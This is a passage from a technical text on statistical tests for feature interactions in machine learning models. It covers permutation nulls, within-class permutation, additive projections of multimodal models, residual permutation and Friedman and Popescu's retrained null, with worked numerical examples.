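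The analyst would notice the poor accuracy in this example, but a model that misses an interaction can still be accurate. With the same features and a target of 10x1 + x1x2, one-split trees can explain 100/101 of the target's variance without capturing any of the interaction.

A rejection is more informative because an unusually high score is evidence of an interaction in the target. The strength of this evidence depends on how closely the artificial data match the real source, including the correlations between features.

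### True to the model or true to the data

The choice of hypothesis depends on what the analyst wants to explain. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) make this argument about two kinds of Shapley values for single features. Interventional values break the correlation between the features whose values are known and the others, so they credit only features that the model uses. Observational values preserve the correlation, so they can credit a feature that the model ignores if it is correlated with one that the model uses.

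Chen and colleagues tested both kinds on a model of loan defaults. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them to their averages, one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking, because changing a feature the model ignores doesn't change the prediction. An applicant who wants to know what to change therefore needs an explanation that is true to the model.

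Their other experiment used gene activity data from leukaemia patients. They simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 genes out of 1,000, plus noise, and fitted a linear model that tends to select only a few genes from each correlated group. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes. A biologist wants to find the genes that affect the response, including any the model left out, so needs an explanation that is true to the data.

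The same reasoning applies to interactions. Suppose a lender's model penalises low income only in applicants under 30. The penalty affects those applicants whether it reflects real repayment patterns or noise in the training sample, so an auditor should test f itself. The lender could not defend the penalty by showing that other models trained by the same procedure have equally large interactions. Flexible models are almost never exactly additive, so the auditor will usually care more about the size of the interaction than about whether it exists. But for an engineer debugging a model that is supposed to be additive, one non-zero double difference is enough to show a fault, and the four inputs used to compute it reproduce that fault.

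Scientists usually want to know whether the features interact in the target. For example, Mentch and Hooker analysed data from ornithologists who suspected that mercury and acid deposition interact in their effect on wood thrush populations. Double differences in a forest trained on those data would be non-zero even if the two pollutants did not interact, so the query check could not test the ornithologists' suspicion.

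Audits sometimes need both kinds of Shapley value. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model of mortality without body mass index, and observational Shapley values still gave body mass index credit because it correlates with features in the model. They suggest using this to detect models that rely indirectly on a sensitive feature their developers removed. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) compares the two kinds of value in a method for inspecting equal treatment, using four prediction tasks from US census data.

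Statistical tests can also help determine whether something a fixed model does improves its predictions. *AICO* (Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn, 2026) treats f as given and tests it on cases held out from training. For each case, it replaces one feature with a reference value, such as the feature's training average, and records how much the prediction error rises. If the feature does not help, the median change is zero or negative. An increase in 60 of 100 cases would give a p-value of about 0.03 in a simple sign test, which is the probability of getting at least 60 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin. The randomness comes from which cases end up in the test set, so the method needs no retraining. It tests single features, but one could also test whether the interaction between a pair of features in f makes its predictions for new cases more accurate. In the forest example it would not,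 because the interaction there comes entirely from noise in the training data.

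## Permuting one feature against the others

Permuting one feature's column doesn't give a null distribution for an interaction score, because it changes the inputs but leaves f as it was, including any interaction in it. The procedure is copied from the fertiliser test. One shuffles the x1 values, leaves the other columns alone, feeds the altered rows to the trained model and recomputes the H-statistic. A thousand repetitions give a thousand scores to compare with the original. This takes little compute because it needs no retraining.

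Suppose f = x1x2, and each column is −1 in half the rows and 1 in the other half. Each column averages zero, so both separate effects are flat and H² is 1. Reordering a column doesn't change its average, so H² stays 1 after every permutation except the rare ones that make x1x2 the same in every row, which leave H² undefined. Barring those, all 1,000 permuted scores tie with the observed one, so p = (1 + 1,000)/(1 + 1,000) = 1. For the additive function x1 + x2, every score is 0, and the p-value is again 1.

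With rows that played no part in training, the procedure is a valid test of a different hypothesis, namely that x1 is independent of the other features. Suppose f = x1 + x2 + x1x2, with balanced columns whose correlation is r. Subtracting the separate effects leaves x1x2 − r, which has variance 1 − r², while f has variance 3 + 2r − r². The ratio simplifies to

H² = (1 − r)/(3 − r)

Permuting x1 brings r close to zero. With 400 rows, about 95 percent of the permuted H² scores fall between 0.31 and 0.36. For the same f, with a double difference of 4, the p-value depends on the original correlation. If the correlation was −0.5, the observed H² is 0.43, above practically all the permuted scores, and p is about 0.001. If it was 0.5, the observed H² is 0.20 and p is about 1.

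### Separate and joint permutations

Column permutations are more useful when the analyst measures how much they increase the loss, here the average squared difference between outcome and prediction. Let I1 be the increase from permuting x1, I2 the increase from permuting x2, and I12 the increase from permuting both. If the two features contribute separately, one might expect I12 to equal I1 + I2, which makes I1 + I2 − I12 a candidate measure of interaction.

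Suppose the features are independent and f equals the target function, so that y is f(x) plus noise. The noise adds the same amount to the loss before and after a permutation, so I1 is the average squared change in the prediction, E[(f(x) − f(x'))²], where x' is x with its x1 taken from another case.

The functional ANOVA decomposition gives the size of this change. Terms without x1 are the same at x and x', so they cancel. A term with x1 appears once at the old value and once, with a minus sign, at the new value. These two copies are uncorrelated, because the term averages to zero over x1, so together they contribute twice the term's variance. Let V1 and V2 be the variances of the main effects and V12 the variance of the pair term. If there are no other features,

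I1 = 2(V1 + V12)

I2 = 2(V2 + V12)

I12 = 2(V1 + V2 + V12)

and therefore

I1 + I2 − I12 = 2V12

For f = x1 + x2 + x1x2, with independent features equal to −1 or 1 with equal probability, each of the three terms has variance 1, and the result is 4 + 4 − 6 = 2. With more features, the result is twice the combined variance of all terms that contain both x1 and x2. It is also 2 for x1 + x2 + x1x2x3, where the pairwise H-statistic is 0 because averaging over x3 removes the interaction. iLOCO combines its losses in the same way, but drops features and retrains the model instead of permuting them.

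A trained model rarely equals the target. In the general case, with features still independent, the measure is twice the covariance between the interaction in f and the interaction in the target. If the target is x1 + x2 and the model has learned x1 + x2 + 0.2x1x2 from noise, the expected increases on new cases are 2, 2 and 4, and the measure is zero. A positive value is evidence that the model has learned a real interaction, but a value of zero does not show that f is additive. To measure the interaction in f alone, an analyst can use the model's own predictions as the outcomes, which makes the measure twice the variance again.

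The derivation fails when the features are correlated. Let f = x1 + x2, with a correlation of 0.5 between the features. Permuting either feature alone still raises the loss by 2. Applying the same permutation to both columns, so that each case receives both values from one other case, raises it by 6, because x1 + x2 has variance 3. The result is 2 + 2 − 6 = −2, although f is additive and should give 0. Permuting the two columns separately gives 2 + 2 − 5 = −1, which is also wrong. If the correlation is −0.5, a shared permutation gives 2 + 2 − 2 = 2, the same value that the real interaction produced above. Conditional permutation, which reorders a feature only among similar cases, is an attempt to address this problem.

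These permutations estimate an average loss over random pairings. Repeating them makes that estimate more precise but doesn't produce a null distribution. The remaining uncertainty comes from which cases are in the evaluation set. To estimate it, one resamples the evaluation rows with replacement and recomputes the losses, several hundred times. If the features are independent, an interval well above zero suggests a real interaction. For the additive function with correlation −0.5, more evaluation data would only narrow the interval around 2, even though the function has no interaction.

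Some studies permute only one part of the input. *Loop Before You Leap* (2026), a study of training on limited data, evaluates models that predict image captions. It computes the loss on 50,000 training captions twice, once with each caption's own image features and once with features from other captions in the sample. For every model and random seed, at least 98.6 percent of captions have a higher loss with the wrong features, so the models clearly use the images. But an additive model's loss would increase too, since permuting x2 raises the loss of x1 + x2 by 2.

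*The Importance of Encoder Choice* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from a similar comparison. Its models combine images with tabular data. For each test case, it keeps one input, draws the other at random 256 times, and computes F1, a measure of classification accuracy. It interprets a higher score for the intact pairs as "confirming a genuine cross-modal interaction". The higher score shows that the randomly drawn input matters, but both inputs also matter in an additive model, which has no interactions.

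### Reordering features within classes

Permuting a feature's values across all rows breaks the link between that feature and the class. GoldenEye, a 2014 algorithm for exploring trained classifiers, avoids this by permuting values only among cases of the same class. It also divides the features into groups and permutes the features in each group together.

Suppose a lender has the income, age and loan size of customers who repaid and customers who defaulted, and puts income and age in one group. The permutation shuffles loan sizes among the defaulters and, separately, among the customers who repaid, while keeping each customer's income and age together. Each feature keeps its distribution within each class, so loan size is as informative by itself as before. The permutation also preserves the relationship between income and age, but it destroys any relationship between loan size and those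 two features within a class.

Henelius, Puolamäki and Ukkonen (2016), in *Finding Statistically Significant Attribute Interactions*, turned this scheme into a significance test. Their null hypothesis is that the groups are independent of each other within each class. If so, every dataset that the permutation can produce is as probable as the original, which makes the original exchangeable with the permuted ones. The test runs as follows:

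1. Train a classifier on the original data and measure its accuracy on separate test data.
2. Permute the training data within classes, train a new classifier of the same type, and measure its accuracy on the same unaltered test data.
3. Repeat the second step 250 times.
4. Compute the p-value from the number of permuted datasets that give at least the original accuracy, with the usual extra 1 in the numerator and denominator.

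If the classifier relies on relationships between groups, breaking them lowers its accuracy and the p-value is small. Because the classifier is retrained, the test concerns the process that generated the data, whereas GoldenEye describes a particular classifier's function, including any structure due to overfitting. Henelius and colleagues present their test as a replacement for GoldenEye's heuristic.

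The method was tested on a simulated dataset with two classes of 500 cases. Features 1 and 2 are informative only in combination, feature 3 carries some information by itself, and feature 4 is noise. The classifiers were a support vector machine and a random forest, which can both learn interactions, and naive Bayes, which treats features as independent within each class. The table gives average accuracy, with p-values in brackets.

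| Training data | Support vector machine | Random forest | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.904 | 0.904 | 0.756 |
| Features 1 and 2 together, others separate | 0.899 (0.378) | 0.905 (0.594) | 0.756 (1) |
| All four separate | 0.738 (0.004) | 0.720 (0.004) | 0.756 (1) |

The two flexible classifiers lose about 17 percentage points or more when features 1 and 2 are separated, and the p-value is 1/251, the lowest that 250 permutations allow. Naive Bayes never used the combination, so it loses nothing and gives a p-value of 1 whatever the data contain, as do the one-split trees that could not learn x1x2.

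Henelius and colleagues find a grouping automatically with a search procedure called ASTRID. At each step, it detaches the feature whose separation reduces accuracy the least. It then cuts the resulting order into groups and keeps the finest grouping with a p-value of at least 0.05. The researchers use half of each dataset for training, a quarter for the search and a quarter for the p-values.

Results varied widely across nine public datasets. In a diabetes dataset, all eight features could be separated without a detectable loss in performance for either the support vector machine or the random forest. In an image segmentation dataset, the support vector machine needed 15 of the 18 features to stay in one group. Results also depended on the classifier. In a chess endgame dataset with 36 features, the largest group had 4 features with the support vector machine and 24 with the random forest.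 If the test doesn't reject a grouping, that means only that separating the groups caused no detectable loss for that particular classifier. Henelius and colleagues warn that failing to reject a grouping does not make it true.

They also warn that a statistically significant loss in accuracy may be too small to matter. In a dataset of credit card applications, separating all 15 features lowered the support vector machine's accuracy from 0.871 to 0.847, with a p-value of 0.028.

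In *Interpreting Classifiers through Attribute Interactions in Datasets*, Henelius, Puolamäki and Ukkonen (2017) used a support vector machine to classify members of the US Congress as Republicans or Democrats from their votes on 16 issues. ASTRID put nine issues in one group, including aid to the Nicaraguan Contras, the MX missile, crime and the budget, and left the other seven separate, including immigration and education spending. They conclude that the classifier uses relationships among the nine votes. The group's members may change from run to run because the search is random and several groupings may do equally well.

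The older test, which separates every feature, comes from *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010), where it is one of two permutation tests for classifiers. On the diabetes data, it gives p-values of 0.62 for the support vector machine and 0.90 for the random forest, consistent with the groupings that ASTRID found.

### Dependence within classes and additive log-odds

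In the 2017 paper, Henelius and colleagues define interacting features as features that are dependent given the class. This differs from non-additivity, although the two are related. If the features are independent within each class, Bayes' rule gives

log-odds of class 1 = log(π1/π2) + Σ log[p1(xj)/p2(xj)]

where π1 and π2 are the shares of the two classes and p1(xj) and p2(xj) are the probability densities of feature j within them. Each term of the sum depends on a single feature, so the log-odds are additive. When only the groups are independent, the log-odds are a sum with one term per group.

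An interaction in the log-odds between features from different groups therefore makes the null hypothesis false. Suppose each feature equals −1 or 1, and the class is 1 when x1 = x2 and 2 otherwise. Neither feature predicts the class alone, but within each class x1 determines x2. Permuting x1 within the classes makes all four combinations about equally common in both, so a classifier trained on the permuted data does no better than chance.

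But features that are dependent within classes can still have additive log-odds. Take two classes of equal size, in which x1 and x2 are normally distributed with variance 1 and correlation 0.8. In class 1 the means are 1 and 0, and in class 2 they are −1 and 0. The log-odds of class 1 are

5.56x1 − 4.44x2

This is linear, with no interaction. The second feature has the same distribution in both classes, so it can't predict the class alone. It helps when combined with x1 because subtracting 0.8x2 from x1 removes part of the noise in x1. The class means of x1 − 0.8x2 are still 1 and −1, but its standard deviation is 0.6, compared with 1 for x1. A classifier that uses this combination is right about 95 percent of the time, which is the probability that a normal variable is less than 1/0.6 = 1.67 standard deviations above its mean.

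Permuting x2 within the classes removes the correlation. In the permuted data x2 is noise, so the best rule uses only the sign of x1. On the unaltered test data, this rule is right about 84 percent of the time. With a few hundred cases, a drop in accuracy from 95 to 84 percent would almost certainly give the smallest possible p-value, even though the best classifier is additive on the log-odds scale. The test has correctly rejected independence within classes, but an analyst would be mistaken to read the result as a departure from additivity.

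The method also needs classes to permute within, and a numeric outcome such as a house price doesn't provide them because hardly any two cases share a value. Henelius and colleagues leave regression to future work.

### Pairing every text with every image

Correlation causes less trouble when the analyst removes the interaction from the predictions and leaves the data unchanged. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, do this for models that classify posts or answer questions using both text and an image. They proposed comparing such a model with the closest additive version of itself. Researchers often credit the model's success to the way it combines text and image, especially if it beats a simpler model, but Hessel and Lee doubted this inference.

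For N pairs of texts and images, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on every text with every image, N² combinations in all, and record its scores for each class before their conversion to probabilities.
2. Average the scores for each text over all the images, and for each image over all the texts.
3. For each original pair, add the text's average to the image's average and subtract the overall average.

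Hessel and Lee prove that this gives the additive function closest to f in squared error over the N² combinations. If the four combinations of two texts and two images score −1, −1, −1 and 3, as in the table for x1 + x2 + x1x2, the additive version scores −2, 0, 0 and 2, leaving a remainder of x1x2. The H-statistic squares the same kind of remainder, but for single features rather than a whole text and a whole image.

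When f is additive, the procedure returns f exactly, even if certain texts usually come with certain images. Correlation therefore cannot produce a false difference, although it can with joint and separate permutations. It can still affect the size of a real difference, because most of the N² combinations are mismatched pairs unlike anything in the training data. The procedure also requires 250,000 predictions for 500 cases. For larger datasets, Hessel and Lee suggest repeating the calculation on random samples of about 500.

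They first tested the method on a simulated task that requires interaction, because the class depends on the sign of a product of "text" and "image" vectors. A neural network was right 99.0 percent of the time, and its additive version 53.8 percent, close to guessing. They then tested LXMERT, a transformer trained on images and text, on two question-answering datasets whose designers had tried to make both inputs necessary. Using its additive version reduced accuracy from 70.3 to 40.5 percent on one and from 60.3 to 41.0 percent on the other. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 23.4 and 18.1 percent, so LXMERT also learned a good deal from the text and image separately.

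Seven other tasks were built from social media posts without such balancing, and on six of them, removing the interactions changed the best model's score by only 0.4 points or less. On the seventh, which was about how text and image relate in tweets, the score fell from 53.4 to 51.0. In one sentiment task, the best interactive model reached 80.9 percent accuracy, compared with 76.1 for a linear model. With its interactions removed, the interactive model still scored 80.7, so nearly all of its gain over the linear model came from better use of each input separately.

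On those six tasks, the best model and its additive version chose the same class in more than 95 percent of cases on average. Models that differed only in their random seed agreed about as often, at 96 percent. Hessel and Lee suggest that the tasks may not need interactions, that the models may need more data to learn them, or that the processing of each input may have been too weak to expose them. These findings cover models from 2020 on particular datasets, and Hessel and Lee say that the method cannot establish what kind of reasoning a task requires.

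Unchanged accuracy does not prove that f is additive, either. For example, a model that scores 1 when a text feature and an image feature are both present, and 0 otherwise, has a double difference of 1. If the four combinations are equally common, its additive version scores −0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75. With a threshold of 0.5, both versions make the same decision every time. Hessel and Lee found that additive models can reproduce 14 of the 16 possible yes-or-no functions of one text feature and one image feature, all except exclusive-or and its opposite. But when they sampled more than 5 million random logical functions with three features on each side, they found none that an additive model could fit perfectly.

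### Recent measures for models with several kinds of input

More recent work often measures the interaction in f without using accuracy. Swift, Ye and O'Reilly (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP*, study models that predict brain tumour patients' survival from tissue images and gene activity. They run each model four times per patient: with both inputs, with only the images, with only the gene data and with neither. They replace a missing input with an average over the dataset. The patient's interaction value is the double difference of the four outputs, divided by two. InterSHAP, which they adapt from classification, compares the total size of these values with the total size of the inputs' separate contributions.

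The dataset has 575 patients, 115 of them held out for testing. In four models that combine the inputs in different ways, the interaction made up between 3.0 and 4.8 percent of the total. The simplest model had the highest percentage and the worst predictions. Even a model designed to multiply the two inputs reached only 3.7 percent. Swift and colleagues conclude that the better models mainly add up separate signals. They acknowledge that processing each input separately beforehand may have absorbed some interactions, which the measure would miss because it starts from the processed inputs.

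The result depended heavily on what replaced a missing input. In one model, the figure was 3.0 percent with the dataset average, 3.5 percent with inputs from randomly chosen patients, and 12.1 percent with zeros. Zeros produce inputs far from those of any real patient, where f may curve in ways that have little effect on its ordinary predictions. An additive function would give 0 percent with all three replacements, and Swift and colleagues confirmed this for a model that adds two independent scores.

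The formula that Swift and colleagues print uses Shapley values as the separate contributions, and each Shapley value already includes half of the double difference. For f = x1x2 the formula gives 1/3, yet they report 99.7 percent for simulated data with a pure exclusive-or pattern. Their calculation probably differs from the printed formula, so the percentages are more reliable for comparing the four models than as actual shares.

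Developers also use InterSHAP to check whether a change in training has worked. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) adds a training objective that rewards combining the inputs. The InterSHAP score rose from 5.78 to 7.32 percent on UR-FUNNY, a humour dataset, and from 1.34 to 2.54 percent on MIMIC, a collection of hospital records. To attribute such an increase to the objective, one has to compare it with the variation between training runs, which shuffling in a single trained model cannot measure. *MultiSHAP* (2025) computes Shapley interactions at a finer scale, between individual words and regions of an image, to show which parts of the two inputs the model combines.

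*Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) instead measures information, using 20 vision-language models and six benchmarks. It separates information that only the text provides from synergy, which is information available only from text and image together. Synergy was larger on three benchmarks, including MMBench and MMStar. On the other three, including MMMU, text alone accounted for more than 60 percent. Like the covariance in the loss-based measure, synergy depends on the data as well as on f. In the two-Gaussian example, x2 is informative only in combination with x1, even though the log-odds are linear.

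### Permuting a feature and retraining

Permuting the inputs to a fixed model f does not change the interactions in f. One might therefore permute x1 in the training data and train a new model on each permuted dataset. These models can learn an interaction between x1 and x2 only by chance. But the permutation also breaks the link between x1 and the outcome, so the models cannot learn the main effect of x1 either. It also removes the correlations between x1 and the other features.

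Losing the main effect can by itself invalidate the null distribution. Suppose y = x1 + x2 plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the analyst fits a linear regression with a product term to 100 cases, in which the four combinations of x1 = ±1 and x2 = ±1 are equally common. The product's estimated coefficient has a standard error of 0.1. An estimate of 0.2 is two standard errors from zero, so its p-value is about 0.05, and it corresponds to an H² of about 0.02.

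Permuting x1 turns its main effect into extra noise. The standard deviation of the noise rises from 1 to about 1.4, and the standard deviation of the product's coefficient rises from 0.1 to about 0.14. The denominator of H² also falls from about 2 to about 1, because it no longer includes the main effect. The retrained models therefore reach an H² of 0.02 whenever the coefficient is more than about 0.14, or one standard deviation, from zero. This happens in about 3 out of 10 permutations, so the p-value is about 0.3, and the test has lost most of its power.

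With decision trees, the error can go in the other direction. When x1 has a strong main effect, an ensemble splits on it often, and mismatched split points create accidental interactions with x2. Permuting x1 makes it useless for prediction, so the trees split on it less and many of these accidental interactions disappear. If the analyst uses a score without the denominator, the null distribution can be too low, which makes the test reject too often when the target is additive.

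The procedure is a valid permutation test of the hypothesis that x1 is jointly independent of the outcome and all the other features. A main effect of x1 or a correlation between x1 and x2 also makes that hypothesis false, so a small p-value is not specific to interaction. A null distribution for interaction requires training data that keep the main effects and correlations and lack only the interaction.

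## Permuting the residuals of an additive fit

Each outcome in the training data is the sum of main effects, interactions and noise. One can build data without the interactions by estimating the main effects and shuffling only the noise. This works if the noise is independent across cases and has the same distribution at all inputs, because it is then exchangeable. The outcomes are not exchangeable, because each also contains the main effects at its own inputs.

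Suppose eight plants grow to these heights, in centimetres:

| | Dry | Watered |
|---|---|---|
| No fertiliser | 10, 11 | 30, 31 |
| Fertiliser | 20, 21 | 44, 45 |

The double difference of the four averages is 44.5 − 30.5 − 20.5 + 10.5 = 4. Plants in the same cell differ by 1, so the double difference has a standard error of 1. A standard analysis of variance gives a p-value of about 0.016.

Shuffling the eight heights among the cells gives a very different answer. Water and fertiliser have large main effects, so the heights range from 10 to 45 and the shuffled double differences are typically about 19 away from zero. The double difference depends only on which four heights enter it with a plus sign, and 54 of the 70 ways to choose them give a value at least as far from zero as 4, so the p-value is 0.77. Even without an interaction, these arrangements would not be equally likely. For example,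 a height of 45 for a dry, unfertilised plant would require about 35 centimetres of noise.

Removing the main effects first solves most of the problem. The best additive fit, computed from the row and column averages, predicts 9.5 and 31.5 in the top row and 21.5 and 43.5 in the bottom row. The residuals, which are the heights minus these predictions, all lie between −1.5 and 1.5. If we shuffle the residuals, only 2 of the 70 choices give a double difference as far from zero as 4, so the p-value is 0.03.

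A different statistic can also solve the problem. The F-ratio from analysis of variance divides the variation due to the interaction by the variation within cells. Shuffling the raw heights puts plants of very different heights in the same cell, which raises both the numerator and the denominator. Of the 2,520 ways to distribute the heights among the cells, 88 give an F-ratio at least as large as the original, for a p-value of 0.035. The F-ratio works because it is approximately pivotal, meaning that its null distribution hardly depends on unknown quantities such as the size of the noise. The H-statistic is not pivotal, because the main effects and the noise both change its null distribution.

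### Permuting outcomes or residuals

Statisticians have long disagreed about how to test an interaction by permutation. Edgington held that no valid permutation test of interaction exists, according to *Permutation Tests for Multi-Factorial Analysis of Variance* (Anderson and ter Braak, 2003). The usual way to make a permutation test exact, so that its type I error equals the stated level, is to hold the other effects constant while shuffling. To test the effect of fertiliser alone, for example, one shuffles heights only among plants with the same watering. A test of the interaction would have to hold the effects of both water and fertiliser constant. Heights could then be shuffled only among plants with the same watering and fertiliser, and the F-ratio would never change. Anderson and ter Braak conclude that, apart from some special cases, no exact permutation test of interaction based on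 the F-ratio exists.

Other statisticians proposed approximate tests:

- Manly permuted the raw outcomes and relied on the F-ratio to cancel out the main effects.
- Freedman and Lane permuted the residuals of a reduced model, which contains the main effects but no interaction. They added the permuted residuals to the reduced model's predictions and analysed the new outcomes exactly like the original ones.
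- Ter Braak permuted the residuals of the full model, which includes the interaction, so a real interaction does not become part of the permuted noise. In the plant example, the full model's residuals are all 0.5 or −0.5, while the reduced model's are as large as 1.5 because they contain the interaction.

Anderson and Robinson (2001), in *Permutation Tests for Linear Models*, compared these methods with an ideal test that subtracts the true main effects, permutes the true errors and adds the main effects back. This test would be exact, but it requires knowing the true main effects. Across 999 permutations of a simulated dataset of 40 cases, Freedman and Lane's statistic had a correlation of 0.999 with the ideal one, compared with 0.85 for Manly's and 0.67 for ter Braak's. In large samples, all three methods converge to the same null distribution, but only Freedman and Lane's also matches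 the ideal statistic on each individual permutation.

Adding the residuals back and refitting also matter. Kennedy proposed permuting the residuals without refitting the main effects. But permuted residuals are slightly correlated with the main effects by chance, and the original analysis would have removed that correlation. Anderson and Robinson show that skipping the refit makes the permuted statistics slightly too small, so the test rejects too often. The error disappears in large samples.

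Anderson and ter Braak simulated a design with two levels of one factor, four of another and five cases per cell. Manly's method and Freedman and Lane's both kept the type I error close to 5 percent, even though the main effects were very large compared with the noise. With normal noise, the standard F-test was slightly more powerful than either. With strongly skewed noise, Freedman and Lane's method, which permutes the reduced model's residuals, was the most powerful of the three.

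### Why estimated residuals are only approximately exchangeable

Residuals are correlated even though the true errors are independent, because each residual depends on averages that include the other cases. Good (2009) points out in *Analysis of MultiFactor Experimental Designs* that two residuals in the same row are correlated differently from two residuals in different rows and columns. Moving residuals between cells therefore changes their joint distribution.

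With two plants per cell, as in the example, independent errors of equal variance give residuals with a correlation of −0.6 for plants in the same cell, −0.2 for plants that share only a row or only a column, and 0.2 for plants that share neither. With 100 plants per cell, all three correlations are within 0.01 of zero, so the residuals behave almost like independent errors.

For some balanced designs, synchronized permutations provide an exact test. They swap the same number of plants between the fertilised and unfertilised rows in the dry column as in the watered column. The swapped plants carry the main effect of fertiliser with them, but this effect changes both columns equally and cancels out of the double difference.

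The restriction leaves few permutations in small samples. In a two-by-two design with three cases per cell, the test statistic can take only nine distinct values, so Good had to test at the 11.2 percent level instead of 10 percent. In a two-by-four design with four cases per cell, synchronized permutations had 53 percent power against one simulated effect, compared with 61 percent for analysis of variance. Good dropped synchronized permutations from the remaining comparisons. Unrestricted permutations were not exact, but their error rates were nearly correct.

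### Gene interactions and the parametric bootstrap

Geneticists face the same problem when they ask whether a gene's effect on a disease depends on another gene or on the environment. *Permutation and parametric bootstrap tests for gene–gene and gene–environment interactions* (Bůžková, Lumley and Rice, 2011) showed that exact permutation tests of such interactions are typically impossible. *Investigating Gene- and Pathway-environment Interaction analysis approaches* (Broc, Evangelou and colleagues, 2018) explains that permuting the disease status makes it independent of both the gene and the environment. The null hypothesis is only that the two don't interact.

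Bůžková, Lumley and Rice recommended a parametric bootstrap, which draws new outcomes from a fitted model instead of reordering the old ones. Broc and colleagues apply it to a yes-or-no disease as follows:

1. Fit a logistic regression with main effects for the gene and the environment but no product term.
2. Use it to compute each person's probability of having the disease.
3. Draw a new disease status for each person with that probability, leaving genes and environment unchanged.
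4. Fit the model with the product term to the new data and record the test statistic.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times.

Someone with a fitted probability of 0.3 thus has the disease in about 30 percent of the artificial datasets. These datasets keep the main effects because the main effects determine the probabilities.

Permuting outcomes can still give the right answer in practice. *Assessing interactions between the associations of common genetic susceptibility variants, reproductive history*, a study of breast cancer risk, tested 72 interactions using 10,000 bootstrap datasets. Its p-values, adjusted for the number of tests, agreed to two decimal places with those from a standard permutation test. The study used likelihood ratio tests, which are approximately pivotal in large samples, so the main effects missing from the permuted data would have had little influence on the null distribution.

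Bůžková's later comparison, *Interaction Testing*, notes that permuting outcomes may not even be approximately valid for continuous and binary data. It adds a test that permutes the residuals of the null model, and it compares the methods on continuous, count and binary outcomes.

### Friedman and Popescu's procedure

For a trained model there is usually no formula for the null distribution of an interaction score, and the score is rarely pivotal. Friedman and Popescu therefore combine an additive fit with retraining:

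1. Train the full model on the original data and compute its interaction score.
2. Train an additive model, FA, on the same data. For their tree-based models, they do this by allowing each tree only one split.
3. Compute each case's residual, y − FA(x).
4. Permute the residuals and add them to the additive predictions to get new outcomes.
5. Train the full model on the original features and the new outcomes, with exactly the same procedure as in step 1, and compute its score.
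6. Repeat steps 4 and 5, and compare the original score with the resulting scores.

In symbols, the new outcome of case i is

ỹi = FA(xi) + [yp(i) − FA(xp(i))]

where p(i) is the case whose residual moves to case i. The features stay in their original rows, so all their correlations survive. The target function of the artificial data is FA, which has no interactions, and the noise has the same distribution as the residuals. Any interaction in the new models must therefore come from noise or from the training procedure. The result is a retrained null, a null distribution from models trained afresh on each altered dataset.

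One round with four cases looks like this:

| x1, x2 | y | Additive fit | Residual | Permuted residual | New outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1, 1 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1 | 5 |
| 1, −1 | 5 | 6 | −1 | −1 | 5 |
| 1, 1 | 11 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 11 |

Suppose the full model is a tree that reproduces its training data exactly. On the original data, its double difference is 11 − 5 − 3 + 1 = 4, and H² is 4/56, or about 0.07. On the new data, the double difference is 11 − 5 − 5 + (−1) = 0, so H² is 0. Permuting the residuals also changed the main effect of x2. Raising x2 from −1 to 1 adds 4 on average in the original data and 6 in the new data. The procedure preserves the main effects in the target of the artificial data, but each sample varies around that target.

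The two positive and two negative residuals have six distinct arrangements. Two of them give an H² of 4/56 and the other four give 0, so the p-value is 2/6. Four cases are far too few for a significant result.

FA excludes all interactions, including those between pairs that the analyst isn't testing. If x1 and x3 interact in the target, FA can't represent that interaction, so it is left in the residuals and permuted as noise. An analyst who wants to test only x1 and x2 can use a less restricted additive fit, such as boosted trees in which no single tree may use both features. The artificial data then keep every other interaction that the trees can learn.

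Residuals don't work for yes-or-no outcomes. If the outcomes are coded −1 and 1, adding a residual of −0.6 to a prediction of 0.4 gives −0.2, which is not a possible outcome. Friedman and Popescu instead draw each new outcome at random, with

P(ỹi = 1) = (1 + FA(xi))/2

and they replace values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. A prediction of 0.4 thus gives a probability of 0.7. This version permutes nothing, and like the method for gene interactions it is a parametric bootstrap. However, its null hypothesis concerns additivity on the scale of probabilities (apart from the cut-offs), whereas a logistic regression without product terms is additive in the log-odds.

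### Results on simulated data and house prices

Friedman and Popescu tested the procedure on 5,000 simulated cases with 100 features, eight of which affected the outcome. The target contained a three-way interaction among x1, x2 and x3, a two-way interaction between x4 and x5, a wave-shaped main effect of x6, and linear effects of x7 and x8. The standard deviation of the noise was half that of the target.

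They trained ten models on artificial additive data. For each feature, they subtracted the average null score from the observed H and compared the difference with the standard deviation of the null scores. The features x1, x2 and x3 showed strong interactions, and x4 and x5 somewhat weaker ones. They found no evidence of interactions for x6 to x10. The result for x6 is useful because its effect is highly nonlinear, and this curvature did not produce a false sign of interaction.

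The same method then identified the interacting groups. The pairwise scores showed x1 interacting with x2 and x3, and x4 and x5 interacting only with each other. The three-way score for x1 and x2 stood out only when the third feature was x3. Including interactions also reduced the error in estimating the target. Relative to the error from always predicting the median, it was 0.18 for the full model and 0.43 for an additive model.

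Friedman and Popescu's real-data example used 506 neighbourhoods in the Boston area, with 13 features for predicting the median house value. Five features showed strong evidence of interactions: air pollution, the number of rooms, distance to employment centres, the pupil–teacher ratio and the percentage of "lower status" residents. The number of rooms interacted with pollution and with the pupil–teacher ratio. The percentage of lower-status residents interacted with pollution and with distance to employment. They found no three-way interactions involving the number of rooms or the percentage of lower-status residents. Several interactions were clearly distinguishable from the null distribution, even though the additive model's prediction error of 0.37 was only slightly worse than the full model's 0.33.

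Ten null models are enough to roughly compare the observed score with the mean and standard deviation of the null scores, but not to get a small p-value. If the observed score exceeds all ten null scores, p is 1/11, or about 0.09. Reaching 0.05 requires at least 19 null models, and a stable estimate requires many more.

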